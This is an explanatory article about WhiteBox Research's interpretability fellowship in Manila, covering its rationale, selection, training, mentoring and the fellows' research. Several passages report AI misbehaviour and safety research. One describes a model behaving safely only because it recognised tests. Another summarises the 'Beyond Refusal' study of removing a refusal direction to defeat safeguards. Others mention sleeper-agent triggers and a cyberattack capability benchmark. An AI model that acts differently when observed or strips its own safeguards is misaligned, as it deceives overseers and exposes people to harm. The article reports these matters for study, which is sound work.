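# WhiteBox Research and its AI Interpretability Fellowship in Manila

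## Why WhiteBox chose interpretability and Manila

WhiteBox Research was a small nonprofit in Manila that trained beginners in AI safety research, which aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Clark Urzo, Brian Tan and Kriz Tahimic founded it in August 2023. Its main activity was a free, part-time fellowship, first run in 2024, with two months of training followed by three months of mentored research. The founders explained why they chose interpretability and Manila on Manifund, a website where projects post public funding proposals. Their proposals and the progress updates beneath them make up most of the public record on WhiteBox.

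Unlike most AI safety training programmes, WhiteBox taught a single subject, mechanistic interpretability, and did so in Southeast Asia, far from the field's centres in London and the San Francisco Bay Area.

### The subject and its list of problems

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network's behaviour by finding the internal parts and computations that produce it. Engineers design how a network learns, but nobody writes down what each of its millions or billions of learned numbers is for.

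*We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*, the write-up of a winning hackathon project, gives a small example. GPT-2 Large, an early language model, produces text one word at a time, so it has to choose "a" or "an" before producing the noun that follows. The researchers gave it a sentence about picking fruit from an apple tree, which made "an" the more likely next word, and then the same sentence with a lemon tree, which made "a" more likely. When they copied the value of one neuron from the apple run into the lemon run, it restored half of the original preference for "an". This showed that the neuron matters to the choice, but the researchers said they still could not fully explain how the model makes it.

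Neel Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2022) collects puzzles of about this size. Nanda, one of the field's founding figures, wrote the list mainly for newcomers who wanted to know where to start. It covers nine areas, from tiny language models to image classifiers, and one problem is to work out how a one-layer network adds five-digit numbers. Nanda graded the problems from A to D by difficulty and gave very rough time estimates. A beginner with some preparation might finish an A problem in a few days to two weeks. A B problem would take at least several weeks, and a C problem could fill an internship of two or three months. D problems were ambitious ideas that still needed planning.

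In its founding proposal, WhiteBox Research named substantial progress on the 200 problems as an aim, while conceding that they were not necessarily the most important ones in the field. The problems appealed to WhiteBox because few people had tried them, so solving one would show that a trainee could produce work others could build on. In a 2024 update, Tan was more modest, calling the problems "forcing functions" for learning the fundamentals and saying that WhiteBox did not expect its fellows to produce immediately useful research.

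### The founders and their advisers

Urzo, who led the training, was a part-time independent researcher in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. He had remotely attended the winter 2022 workshops of MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with established ones, and helped teach an introductory safety course in 2023. Before that, he had worked briefly as a machine learning engineer and co-founded a virtual reality company whose products included training for aircraft crews.

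Tan ran operations and marketing. He had co-founded EA Philippines, the national group of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Since late 2021, he had worked as a contractor supporting effective altruism groups around the world. Tahimic was a fourth-year computer science student writing a thesis on superposition, the tendency of neural networks to represent more concepts than they have neurons.

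Kyle Reynoso joined as a part-time teaching assistant in February 2024, and took on more of the work after Tahimic left during the first cohort. He had finished a computer science degree at the University of the Philippines Diliman in 2023 and worked as a machine learning engineer for an Australian startup. He later became WhiteBox's Learning Director and, according to AI Safety Diliman's *Intro to AI Safety Talk*, designed its interpretability curriculum. Callum McDougall, co-founder of the technical training programme ARENA, agreed to advise WhiteBox from the start. By mid-2024, Lee Sharkey, an established interpretability researcher, was also advising it.

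The team had more experience in organising and teaching than in interpretability. When they applied for funding, Tahimic was working through Nanda's beginners' guide and Tan had started on its prerequisites. They budgeted a fifth of their working time for their own study.

### From beginners to a research community

WhiteBox's theory of change, its account of how its activities should lead to its goal, began with finding able beginners. WhiteBox planned to take 10 to 15 people from groups that had already passed a hard selection, such as science olympiad contestants and pupils of the best science high schools, and to screen them for motivation first and ability second. It assumed that the Philippines had such people and that nobody else was offering them a way into safety research.

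The trainees would then study interpretability for eight weeks and test their skills in a public hackathon, aiming for at least third place. Next, they would attempt problems from Nanda's list, initially aiming to solve one decisively and write it up in depth. They could use that work as evidence of their ability when applying to later programmes. WhiteBox wanted at least three people capable of serious research by the end of its first nine months, and cited admission to MATS as an example of that standard. Over several rounds, these people would form the core of a research community. After two cohorts in Manila, the fellowship would open to applicants from all of Southeast Asia.

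The last step seems the weakest. MATS, the most prestigious programme WhiteBox named, brings its participants to Berkeley, so the fellows who did best would be the most likely to leave. Some alternatives, such as Apart Research's Apart Lab, allowed remote work. In its 2024 proposal, WhiteBox published targets for problems solved, places won and hours spent on safety work, but none for how many fellows would stay in the region or return to it.

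### The case for one narrow subject

WhiteBox's main argument for interpretability was that it has "tight feedback loops". Someone who suspects that a neuron promotes the word "an" can overwrite the neuron's value and see within seconds whether the output changes, using a free model small enough for an ordinary computer. A beginner can make many wrong guesses in an afternoon and learn something from each, which few other questions in AI safety allow.

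The founders also thought that in-depth training was underexplored. BlueDot Impact's AI Safety Fundamentals course and the ML4Good programme introduced newcomers to many alignment topics. The founders knew of only one interpretability programme that had trained a whole group in depth, Redwood Research's REMIX. In a comment on another Manifund project, Urzo argued that each branch of alignment has its own prerequisites, which for interpretability include linear algebra, Python and the habit of not explaining a network as if it were a person. He expected these prerequisites to deepen over time. If only researchers in Berkeley could teach them, he argued, their time would become the bottleneck, so someone should learn to teach the material without them.

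In his own introduction, however, Nanda wrote that the bar for starting research was fairly low, but that doing it well was a difficult skill and especially hard to gain without a mentor. WhiteBox could also cover less in depth than it had planned, because its first fellows were young and inexperienced. Tan wrote in March 2024 that the training phase would have to spend more time on prerequisites than ARENA did, so much of the interpretability might have to wait until the research phase.

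Gaurav Yadav, who had spent over a year building effective altruism groups, raised two doubts in a comment on the founding proposal. He was 60% sure that interpretability was already slightly saturated, and 45% sure that attacking open problems in short sprints was a poor way to learn. Urzo and Tan answered the second doubt by explaining that they wanted fast exploration, which meant breaking a question into two dozen smaller ones, each doable in a sitting, and finding the dead ends early.

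They did not respond to the point about saturation, although they had a partial answer. WhiteBox had called only the listed problems neglected, not the whole field. As evidence, it cited a tracker of the kind that Jay Bailey's *Spreadsheet for 200 Concrete Problems in Interpretability* describes, in which people record existing work on each problem so that others don't repeat it. Yadav was probably right about the field as a whole. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, said it had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

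### How the field has restated its problems

On 19 July 2024, Nanda added a note to the list saying that it was out of date and that he no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems worth working on. The list did not mention sparse autoencoders, for instance, a technique for separating a network's tangled internal activity into simpler features. WhiteBox's first fellows were in the middle of their research phase at the time, and six of them were working on problems from the list.

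*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) replaced it. WhiteBox's adviser led this review, and Nanda was among its many co-authors. It covers what the field has yet to establish, grouping the open problems into those of method, those of application and those that involve society and institutions. A newcomer would find far fewer ready-made exercises in it than in its predecessor.

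Sparse autoencoders then lost favour too. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which Nanda leads, spent much of 2024 on them before deciding that they did not justify the field's level of investment. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team went further and gave up complete reverse-engineering as its goal, citing disappointing progress by itself and others. Nanda (2025) explained the change in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* with an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in the company's tests, largely because it could recognise that they were tests. Even with a very incomplete understanding of the model, researchers partly suppressed that recognition by subtracting a single direction from the model's internal activity. Misaligned behaviour then appeared at a rate of about 8%.

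Two papers from 2026 bear more directly on WhiteBox's reasoning. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) complain that much of the field studies small models on simplified tasks, often predicting a single next word, and lacks clear signals of success. This weakens the argument from feedback, because a trainee who learns at once whether a neuron affects a word may never learn whether that finding is useful. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list as an open problem when mechanistic understanding is necessary at all. They call the assumption that it makes AI systems safer "largely untested", and recommend that investors compare its likely safety benefit with other uses of the money before committing to it on a large scale.

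These developments weaken the case for training people only in interpretability, and they weaken the case for using Nanda's list as a yardstick even more. They have less effect on the case for teaching interpretability first. Google DeepMind's team reports that interpretability skills, such as working with a model's internals and testing rival explanations of its behaviour, transfer well to other safety problems. But its members are professional researchers, and the same may not hold for people with five months of part-time training. By mid-2024, WhiteBox had already said it might also train some fellows in evaluations, the testing of what AI models can and will do, because demand for that work was high.

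### The worry about capabilities

A programme like this could also do harm if its graduates went on to make AI more powerful instead of safer. WhiteBox listed this among the ways it could fail. Renan Araujo, who awarded WhiteBox its first grant, shared the concern. He called interpretability "quite dual-use" and thought the first programme of its kind in the region might stir up enthusiasm for advancing AI capabilities.

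WhiteBox thought the risk was small. It trusted that people suited to alignment research would be persuaded by the arguments for safety in open discussion, and it promised not to support anyone seeking capabilities work at a leading AI company. In 2023 it also promised a policy on hazardous information, with expulsion for repeat offenders. The 2024 proposal repeated the other assurances but did not mention that policy. Araujo argued that AI was already so mainstream that one more programme would make little difference to the number of people drawn into capabilities work.

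His answer seems stronger. WhiteBox could withhold its help, but a graduate with marketable skills in machine learning would not need it. The research does have a dual use, since Orgad and colleagues count better performance among the proper uses of interpretability and suggest that interpretability could speed up the design of new models. But beginners' studies of small, old models are unlikely to contribute much to that. Any danger lay in the careers the fellows went on to choose, so the objection applies to almost any good technical training in AI.

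### The case for Manila

WhiteBox's case for Southeast Asia began with the region's population of about 700 million. In 2024 it described the region as having "barely any" other programmes teaching AI safety skills, and Araujo had found no other group trying to fill the gap. Within the region, Manila had widespread English, relaxed visa rules, an active effective altruism community and low costs. In 2023 a furnished one-bedroom flat there rented for $250 to $400 a month.

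Not all of these points supported the fellowship that WhiteBox went on to run. Cheap rent and easy visas matter most to people who move to a city, and the founding proposal also presented Manila as a base for researchers who could not afford London or Berkeley. But fellows in the first two cohorts had to attend in person every Saturday, so the relevant population was that of Metro Manila and its surroundings. The region's 700 million people would matter only once the programme opened to them.

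Yadav thought another hub might be beneficial, but he could not reconcile this with the idea that people interested in alignment might gain more from visiting Berkeley. Urzo and Tan agreed that a visit was worth it for those with the means, but said many potential researchers in Southeast Asia would find the trip too expensive or too hard to arrange, especially with funding so scarce at the time. This left open whether a given sum does more good spent on a programme in Manila or on sending a few people to California. Araujo had the same worry about cost-effectiveness. He funded WhiteBox partly as an experiment, because he thought the field had tried too few programmes outside its hubs to know whether they were cost-effective, and that visa limits kept many talented people away from the hubs. He had spent a year and a half looking for such people in Brazil.

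The gap in the Philippines has since narrowed. AI Safety Diliman, a newer organisation at Reynoso's old university, trains people for both alignment research and governance. Unlike WhiteBox, it starts from the view that the neglected question is how to govern AI systems once they arrive, because the Philippines imports them and has no control over their training. Projects at its May 2026 demo day included a study of how to turn safety principles into enforceable law and workshops with outsourcing workers whose jobs AI is changing (Manila Bulletin, *Philippine researchers push for contextual AI governance*, 2026).

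Being in the Philippines is an advantage for work of that kind, but it makes little difference to interpretability research. Most interpretability methods require direct access to a model's internal numbers, so people outside the large AI companies, whether in Berkeley or Manila, work mainly on openly released models. WhiteBox could therefore teach the subject in Manila, but its fellows had no advantage from being there.

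## How fellows were selected, taught and mentored

The founders thought the project's success depended on whom they chose first. They wrote in their founding proposal, *1.9 FTE for 9 months to pilot a training program in Manila*, that the project could fail early if fewer than ten reasonably talented people joined or if five or fewer finished. Renan Araujo, who awarded the first grant, also worried that they would not find enough talented people.

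### Outreach

WhiteBox spent about a month on marketing and community building for the first cohort. In early 2024, around 27 people attended its online salon, "Career Planning in the Age of AI". Four of them later won places and made up nearly a third of the cohort. Some of the four might have applied anyway, but an online discussion costs little to run.

WhiteBox also opened a group chat server on Discord where fellows could talk with other people interested in the subject. It invited every applicant, including those it rejected. Some of the rejected applicants already knew more about machine learning, so the server kept WhiteBox in touch with people who might suit a later round.

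WhiteBox continued to hold public events after the first cohort finished. On 23 October, apparently in 2024, Ayrton San Joaquin spoke about his work in AI safety and governance, on Zoom and at a venue in Katipunan, near the University of the Philippines. San Joaquin, a Filipino analyst at AI Standards Lab, was helping to write safety standards to support the European Union's AI Act. In 2023, the founders had named him as one of at least 12 people in EA Philippines with a strong interest in AI safety. The event page, WhiteBox Research's *Reflections on AI safety and governance research*, lists 36 attendees.

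WhiteBox also supported an online roundtable that AI Safety Asia, a nonprofit working on AI safety and governance in the region, planned to host on 25 October 2024. The other supporter was DOST-ASTI, a technology institute of the Philippine science department. The announcement, DOST-ASTI's *AI Safety Asia and DOST presents Virtual Roundtable on Asia's Perspective* (2024), invited experts and policymakers to discuss whether AI safety should concern existential risks or a wider range. The topic was not closely related to interpretability, but the event put WhiteBox, a very small organisation, in contact with a government agency.

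Forty-three people attended another WhiteBox salon, *What your categories say about you*, where Urzo discussed how people and AI models divide the world into categories. Attendance at these events shows local curiosity about the subject. It is weaker evidence of a supply of future researchers, because WhiteBox reported a link between attendance and admission only for the careers salon.

### Three stages of selection

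Applicants to the first cohort went through three stages. The first stage began with Bongard problems, visual puzzles in which the solver has to find a rule that every drawing in one group follows and every drawing in a second group breaks. For example, one group might contain only closed shapes and the other only open ones. Interpretability researchers do something similar when they look at the texts that activate a neuron, guess what those texts have in common, and check the guess against texts that leave the neuron inactive. The puzzles require no knowledge of machine learning, which made them a sensible test for beginners.

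The same stage included essay questions on two texts about alignment. In one, Ajeya Cotra distinguishes models that want what their trainers want ("saints") from those that only seek approval ("sycophants") and those that play along for their own purposes ("schemers"). The other, by Lee Sharkey, who later advised WhiteBox, is about ways an AI system might defeat attempts to interpret it. The essays could test whether applicants could follow an argument about AI risk and cared enough to read it closely. WhiteBox wanted to select for motivation before ability, and the essays suited that aim better than any other part of the process. They were also the easiest part to fake, since a chatbot could already write a passable essay in early 2024.

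In the second stage, WhiteBox set coding problems that were tricky even with the help of GPT-4, then one of the strongest language models. These problems tested whether applicants could program when the model's first answer was wrong. Such a test needs new problems almost every year, because newer models can solve the old ones.

The third stage was an unstructured interview, largely modelled on *Conversations with Tyler*, a podcast in which the economist Tyler Cowen interviews guests on a wide range of topics. This format can reveal curiosity that a fixed list of questions would not reveal. But asking each candidate different questions makes their answers harder to compare, and interviewers may favour people who talk well.

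WhiteBox accepted 13 of its 53 applicants, about one in four, against targets of 12 and 50. They were between 18 and 26 years old, with an average age of 21. WhiteBox told its funders about four of them:

- a silver medallist at the International Olympiad in Informatics
- a 19-year-old who had just raised seed money for a startup
- a master's student who had won a gold medal in Taiwan for chemistry research done at high school
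- a fluent speaker of Lojban, an invented language based on formal logic, who had done contract work for an AI safety organisation

These were presumably among the most striking backgrounds in the group, but they still partly address Araujo's worry about talent. They are weaker evidence of how well the selection process worked, because WhiteBox had set out to recruit from olympiads and top schools, and reviewers could see a medal on an application form before the applicant solved any puzzles. WhiteBox's updates on Manifund don't include results for each stage, so it is unclear which stages, if any, predicted who would do well.

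### The Trials Phase

Training ran for 11 weeks, from 24 February to 11 May 2024, rather than the eight weeks in the founding proposal. It included a two-night welcome retreat and eight-hour Saturday sessions. The team changed parts of the programme each week based on how the sessions went.

WhiteBox used a flipped classroom, in which students study the material beforehand and spend class time on exercises. The founders chose this format because they would need to write or collect the materials only once and could then concentrate on helping people with the exercises. Urzo had taught classes of more than 40, so they expected to be able to manage a group of 10 to 15.

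The timetable did not suit the method very well. WhiteBox Research asked fellows for 10 to 15 hours a week, eight of them on Saturday, which left two to seven hours for the study that was supposed to come first. Two hours is very little for someone new to linear algebra or neural networks, so some fellows probably first saw the material in class.

The programme also used mastery learning, in which students move on only after showing command of the current step. This requires checking each student's work often. The team set and collected exercises through GitHub Classroom, a service for distributing programming assignments, and marked them with nbgrader, which can run tests on a student's code and leave the remaining answers for a teacher to grade. Marking must still have been slower than the team wanted, since automating the checks was one of its main plans for the second cohort.

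Mastery learning also assumes that students can progress at different speeds. That is hard to arrange when everyone attends the same Saturday sessions and starts research on the same day. WhiteBox could give slower fellows extra help or keep them out of the research phase, but it could not offer them another month of training.

The choice of young beginners had the largest effect on what the fellows learned. Tan had predicted in March that prerequisites would push much of the interpretability into the research phase, and the two-day hackathon that ended the training phase suggests that he was right. There, the fellows learned to use TransformerLens, a software library for reading and changing the values inside a language model. It is a basic tool for the kind of experiment on Neel Nanda's list of open problems. If the fellows first used it near the end of training, they could not have had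 much practice in such experiments before then. But they learned quickly, and the winning group adapted the study of the "an" neuron to the choice between "has" and "have".

WhiteBox turned down some applicants with more machine learning experience in favor of people it thought had more potential. That may be the better choice over a whole career, but the more experienced applicants would have needed less time on prerequisites and reached interpretability sooner. The choice worked against WhiteBox in the short term, because the fellowship lasted only about six months and WhiteBox had given itself until the end of 2024 to meet its goals for the first cohort.

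### The Proving Ground Phase

Ten of the 13 fellows went on to the research phase, scheduled for 1 June to 31 August. WhiteBox had said that those who succeeded in the Trials would continue, but it did not report whether the other three had been unsuccessful or had dropped out.

Six fellows worked alone, each on one of Nanda's problems. Two became interns at Apart Research, an organisation that runs AI safety hackathons, on a project testing whether AI models could assist in catastrophic cyberattacks. The last two worked together on sleeper agents, models that behave normally until a particular trigger sets off harmful behaviour. They used sparse autoencoders to look for signs of this behaviour inside the model.

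This was more varied than the original plan, in which everyone would have worked through Nanda's list. In April WhiteBox had decided to accept other projects proposed by mentors or by its more advanced fellows, as long as the work gave fellows practice in the fundamentals of interpretability and could end by August. Tan reasoned that promising researchers often have strong opinions about what to work on and are more likely to finish something they chose. He also suggested that a fellow could fix open issues in a mentor's existing project in return for guidance.

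Maheep Chaudhary, Clement Neo and Jonathan Ng, three AI safety researchers from outside WhiteBox, agreed to be mentors. Neo had co-written the study of the "an" neuron that WhiteBox used as its standard for substantial progress on a problem. When recruiting mentors, WhiteBox asked them to meet online with one or two fellows for about 45 minutes a week. That comes to just under ten hours over 13 weeks, during which each fellow was supposed to work for 130 to 195 hours.

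Both phases together took about 24 weeks. At 10 to 15 hours a week, a fellow who finished would have put in 240 to 360 hours, or six to nine weeks of full-time work. WhiteBox charged nothing and offered an honorarium of 10,000 pesos (about $178) to those who completed the fellowship. This works out at 50 to 75 US cents an hour, which might cover transport and meals but could not replace a wage. Anyone who needed to work on Saturdays would have found it hard to take part, which may be one reason the cohort was so young.

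### Were the mentors experienced enough?

Before the programme had any funding, Gaurav Yadav, the community builder who commented on the founding proposal, pointed out that only one team member seemed to have formal mentoring or experience in interpretability. He argued that one person could not easily guide 10 to 15 beginners, and that without more experienced help, the group might follow poor research strategies for a long time before anyone noticed. Araujo shared this concern and expected finding experienced mentors to be the main challenge. The founders had not run a programme like this before, and some of the people they had written to, including Nanda, had not yet replied.

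The founders answered that they could handle the training themselves but would probably need help with the research. They planned to find one research adviser for Urzo and his co-founder Kriz Tahimic, who would in turn advise the fellows. This answer was weak because a fellow's mistake would have reached the adviser only if Urzo or Tahimic had noticed it, and Yadav's point was that they might not.

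WhiteBox later abandoned this arrangement, and its fellows met outside mentors directly. By then Tahimic had left because of health problems, so the original plan would have depended even more on Urzo. With this change, WhiteBox largely conceded Yadav's point about the research phase. The change did less for the training phase, which was still taught by the team, although mistakes there are easier to catch because the exercises have known answers.

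Araujo had funded the project despite his doubts, partly so that the founders could learn by doing. There was no other group in the region, and he thought they could become the experienced people who would guide those who came next. The best evidence for this is Kyle Reynoso, who joined as a teaching assistant and went on from WhiteBox to an interpretability research fellowship at Pivotal Research, according to a speaker biography published by AI Safety Diliman.

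### Sprints or longer projects

Yadav had also doubted that short research sprints were a good way to learn, though he accepted that they might suit smaller tasks. Urzo defended fast exploration because he wanted fellows to get into the habit of thinking about a question while programming, trying each idea in a notebook as it occurred to them. He said he had no interest in writing papers quickly or grinding through the problems like coding puzzles.

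This is a reasonable description of how interpretability researchers explore a new question. Working this way is harder for beginners, because when an experiment shows nothing, the cause may be a bad idea or a bug in the code. An experienced researcher can often tell which, but a novice may abandon a good idea after an afternoon. Fast exploration therefore made the shortage of mentors more serious, though neither side mentioned this in the exchange.

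WhiteBox did not test the original plan. It kept sprints as weekend hackathons, but the six fellows working on Nanda's list had three months for one problem each. The research phase took 130 to 195 hours, or between three and five full-time weeks. If Nanda's rough estimates assume full-time work, this was enough for one of his easiest problems and perhaps for one at the next level, but well short of the two or three months he thought a harder problem could take. With so few hours, fellows had little time for a series of problems, whether or not they worked in sprints.

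### The second cohort and the planned third round

WhiteBox planned to run its second cohort from late September 2024 to March 2025, but later moved the start to October. It wanted at least 12 people to complete the training and at least 10 to complete the research, which would have made the cohort about the same size as the first.

The weekly hours and the two phases stayed the same, but WhiteBox planned to rework the training exercises and automate their marking so that fellows would get feedback sooner. Urzo and Reynoso would spend more time studying interpretability themselves. Outside mentors would return for the research phase, though some fellows might instead join SPAR, a part-time programme that pairs newcomers with research mentors. WhiteBox had also rented an office until May 2025, where members of both cohorts could continue to study and apply for positions after the fellowship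 ended.

Tan reported that WhiteBox received funding for this cohort in September 2024, at the smaller of the two budgets it had proposed. That budget paid for the equivalent of 2.75 full-time staff instead of 3.75, so a team only slightly larger than the existing one had to make the improvements.

The second cohort did begin. WhiteBox wrote a guide for it, the *WhiteBox AI Interpretability Fellowship Primer (Cohort 2)*, and one of Tan's final reports on Manifund mentions its progress so far. But the text of those reports doesn't include dates, the number of fellows, the names of mentors or whether the automated marking worked, so the figures of 12 and ten are only targets.

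WhiteBox planned to open the third round to applicants from all of Southeast Asia for the first time. In April 2024 it described the round as a full-time version of the fellowship lasting one or two months, perhaps from June 2025. By July WhiteBox was considering flying people to Manila for a full-time bootcamp of two to four weeks. Four weeks at 40 hours a week would have roughly matched the time that fellows in Manila spent on the Trials, and could have removed the main obstacle for people living elsewhere, which was the weekly Saturday session. But it would also have left much less time between sessions to absorb the prerequisites that had slowed the first cohort.

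WhiteBox's posts on Manifund do not report that this round took place. One sign that the fellowship reached beyond the Philippines is Reynoso's biography, which credits him with mentoring fellows "in the Philippines and across APAC" (the Asia-Pacific region). WhiteBox's donation page also says it aims to develop researchers in Asia, where it had earlier specified Southeast Asia, but an aim is not evidence of who took part. The biography makes it likely that at least a few fellows lived abroad, but it does not identify their countries or cohort, and WhiteBox could have mentored them online without ever holding the bootcamp.

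## What the fellows produced and how WhiteBox measured it

The best-documented work from the first cohort came from three hackathons in the spring of 2024, each lasting a few days. Much less is public about the three months of research that followed. WhiteBox described those projects in mid-2024, while fellows were still working on them, and published forecasts of how they would turn out.

### Repeating the search for a neuron

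"We has an neuron" won WhiteBox's own two-day hackathon near the end of training. The winning group repeated the experiment in *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*, then applied its methods to the choice between "has" and "have".

The original study began with a search for a sentence that GPT-2 would continue with "an". The researchers found this surprisingly hard, so they switched from the small version of the model to GPT-2 Large, which gave "an" a probability of 64% after their sentence about an apple tree.

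They then looked for where in the model this preference appeared. GPT-2 passes a running total of numbers through its layers, and each layer adds to it. They used a technique called the logit lens to convert the total into word scores after every layer, as if the model had stopped there. The score for "an" jumped relative to "a" at layer 31.

A jump in the score does not prove that the layer causes the choice, so they tested it with activation patching, copying the model's internal values from the apple run into the lemon run one layer at a time. They measured the effect as:

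recovery = (patched − lemon) ÷ (apple − lemon)

Each term is the score for "an" minus the score for "a" in that run. A recovery of 0 means the copied values changed nothing, and 1 means they restored the whole preference. Layer 31 stood out again, so the researchers patched its neurons one at a time. Neuron 892 alone gave a recovery of 50%, compared with 49% for all the layer's neurons together.

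So far they had tested only one pair of sentences. They next ran about 10 million tokens (words and pieces of words) of varied text through the model. The more active the neuron was, the more often "an" was the top prediction, and at the highest activations it always was. The neuron's output weights also closely matched the model's internal code for "an", which suggests that the neuron works by adding that code to the running total. But the match between activation and prediction was noisy, and other neurons may contribute. When the researchers looked for a similar neuron for "though", the one they found also predicted "however".

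"Has" and "have" make a sensible next test because the choice between them usually depends on a subject already in the text, whereas the choice between "a" and "an" depends on a word the model has yet to produce. Patching could still work, for instance with two sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. WhiteBox does not mention in its summary which parts of the model the fellows found, or how much of the preference those parts restored.

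The fellows repeated the study in two days with unfamiliar software. This was a good sign, but it does not show that they could do their own research, because the study supplied the question and the order of the steps, and its code was public.

### Two prizes in May 2024

Fellows also won prizes at two public hackathons run by Apart Research. Four of them came third in its AI Security Evaluation Hackathon on 25–27 May, winning $300 for "Say No to Mass Destruction". According to its subtitle, the entry is a benchmark of whether models refuse to answer dangerous questions, but WhiteBox's account omits its method and results. Kyle Reynoso, then WhiteBox's teaching assistant, advised the team, but the work was otherwise the fellows' own, so the prize is the clearest outside recognition of what the cohort could do.

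It also roughly met the hackathon target WhiteBox Research had set in 2023. The prize was for work on evaluations, so it did not measure how well the fellows had learned interpretability.

Three weeks earlier, a different team had won first place and $1,000 at Apart's hackathon on AI and democracy. Of its three members, only Ivan Enclonar was a fellow. Reynoso was on WhiteBox's staff, and WhiteBox does not describe the third member, Lexley Villasis, as either a fellow or an employee.

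In *Beyond Refusal*, Enclonar, Reynoso and Villasis studied how to keep dangerous knowledge out of openly released models. Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests, but earlier research had found that refusal depends on a single direction in the model's internal activity, which anyone who can edit the model can remove. A newer method, called unlearning, trains the model to lose the dangerous knowledge while keeping the rest. The three researchers asked whether removing a direction would also defeat unlearning. They compared an open model, Zephyr 7B, with a version of it trained with unlearning.

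Adding or removing the refusal direction did not change the unlearned model's garbled answers to hazardous questions, and stronger changes produced only blank lines. Rewording the questions sometimes produced coherent text, but the team reported that this text never pointed to the correct answer. The model could still define individual terms but could not combine them into a harmful answer.

The team concluded that the model had probably forgotten the dangerous details. A failed attack doesn't show this, because the knowledge might still be in the model and a different attack might reach it. The team had listed this question in its plan, but its experiments did not settle it. The evidence on rewording was also less clear than the main text suggests. In an appendix, the team wrote that the model seemed to pick answers to reworded multiple-choice questions at random, and said they were unsure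 whether those answers were strictly wrong.

In a second experiment, the team subtracted one model's internal activity on harmful prompts from the other's and added the difference to the ordinary model. This disrupted the model's answers to harmful prompts but didn't affect its answers to safe ones. The team suggested that regulators might one day require AI companies to add such a "scrubbing" vector to open models before release. That proposal went well beyond the evidence, which came from preliminary tests on one pair of models with no reported success rates. Someone who can edit an open model could also remove the vector, and the team did not show how to prevent that.

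According to Apart's *Results from the AI x Democracy Research Sprint* (2024), the project was one of four winners among 23 final entries. One judge, Simon Lermen, thought the results seemed to support the claims made for unlearning, and another, Nina Rimsky, suggested trying the same attacks on other unlearning methods. First place was a good result for WhiteBox, but Reynoso already worked as a machine learning engineer, so it is hard to know how much the fellowship's ten weeks of training contributed.

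### The three months of research

Six of the ten fellows in the research phase each took a problem from Neel Nanda's list. WhiteBox did not identify the six problems in its proposal, and its later posts on Manifund describe no solutions. Tan's final reports there account for the money spent and link to a retrospective on the first cohort for the results.

WhiteBox did set a clear standard for these projects. A fellow would make "substantial progress" by producing a paper, post or demonstration at least as rigorous as the study of the "an" neuron. That study had begun as a hackathon entry, so the standard was realistic for a beginner working part-time for three months. But it required more than finding a neuron that looked promising in one sentence, because the researchers had checked theirs against a large body of text and explained how it might work.

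Two other fellows interned on what WhiteBox called Apart's Catastrophic Cybersecurity Evals Project. *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (Anurin, Ng and colleagues, 2024), published that October, probably came from this project. The names are similar, and the paper's second author, Jonathan Ng, was one of WhiteBox's outside mentors.

The benchmark tests whether AI agents can carry out the kinds of steps used in a cyberattack. Ng, Anurin and colleagues explain in a post, also titled *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)*, that they wrote 15 new challenges so that models could not rely on memorised solutions. The challenges cover all 14 categories in a standard catalogue of attack techniques. In each challenge, the agent has to find a secret string of text inside an isolated test system.

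Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, two of the strongest models of the time, scored 75% and 73%. Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights anyone could download, was close behind at 69%. Agents solved one challenge in only 3% of attempts, though the researchers had expected it to be very easy. Irrelevant text around the answer may have caused the failures. Ng and colleagues cautioned that their challenges were probably toy tasks compared with real attacks.

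3CB was more substantial than what a beginner would normally produce alone, but it is unclear what the fellows contributed. Enclonar, the only fellow WhiteBox named in its proposal, is not among the paper's five authors. If the interns did work on 3CB, the experience of working in a professional team may have been worth more to them than solving a small problem alone.

The last two fellows planned to use sparse autoencoders to interpret and reduce the behaviour that a sleeper agent's trigger sets off. In principle, a researcher could look for features that activate with the trigger and then suppress them. This is difficult because one feature may capture only part of the behaviour, and suppressing it may damage other abilities. WhiteBox's proposal includes no results from this project, which was still in progress.

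The second cohort is harder still to assess, because Tan's final reports refer to progress in it but name no projects, papers or posts by its fellows.

### What the survey can show

WhiteBox surveyed the first cohort after the training phase, and 10 of the 13 participants replied. On average, they rated their likelihood of recommending it to a future participant at 9.5 out of 10. WhiteBox also reported a net promoter score of +89, which is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or below.

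These figures are slightly inconsistent. With ten replies, each person counts for ten percentage points, so the net promoter score must be a multiple of ten. Nine replies could produce +89 if eight people answered 9 or 10 and one answered 7 or 8. But nine whole-number answers cannot average 9.5; the closest averages, to one decimal place, are 9.4 and 9.6. WhiteBox may have left one person out of one calculation, or made a small mistake. Either way, nearly everyone who replied was very happy with the training.

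The three missing replies matter little for the average, because they would have had to average about 5 to pull the whole group down to WhiteBox's target of 8.5. They are a bigger problem for finding out what went wrong, since three people also did not continue to the research phase. If they were the same three, the survey missed the participants most likely to have had complaints.

High satisfaction was useful to WhiteBox, which needed fellows to stay for five months and tell their friends about the programme. But it is poor evidence of learning, because people can enjoy a course and still be unable to do research afterwards. The fellowship was also free and began with a retreat, and most of these young beginners probably had no similar programme to compare it with.

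Participants also reported more interest in becoming AI interpretability or safety researchers. The average answer moved from "neutral" before training to ranking this work among their top three career plans afterward. This result is more relevant to WhiteBox's purpose, but participants reported their plans to their own teachers just after an intensive course, so what they did a year later would be better evidence.

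### The forecasts of mid-2024

WhiteBox set three main goals for the rest of 2024 and three larger ones for January to May 2025. Small training programmes rarely publish forecasts of their own success, but WhiteBox had its three team members each estimate the probability of meeting the goals and published the averages. It also opened prediction markets where the public could bet on the 2024 goals.

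The probabilities for 2025 assumed that WhiteBox had already met the matching goal for 2024. Multiplying the two gives the chance of meeting both:

| Goal | 2024 | 2025, if the 2024 goal was met | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open problems solved or substantially advanced | At least 4 by the end of September: 54% | At least 8 more: 55% | 30% |
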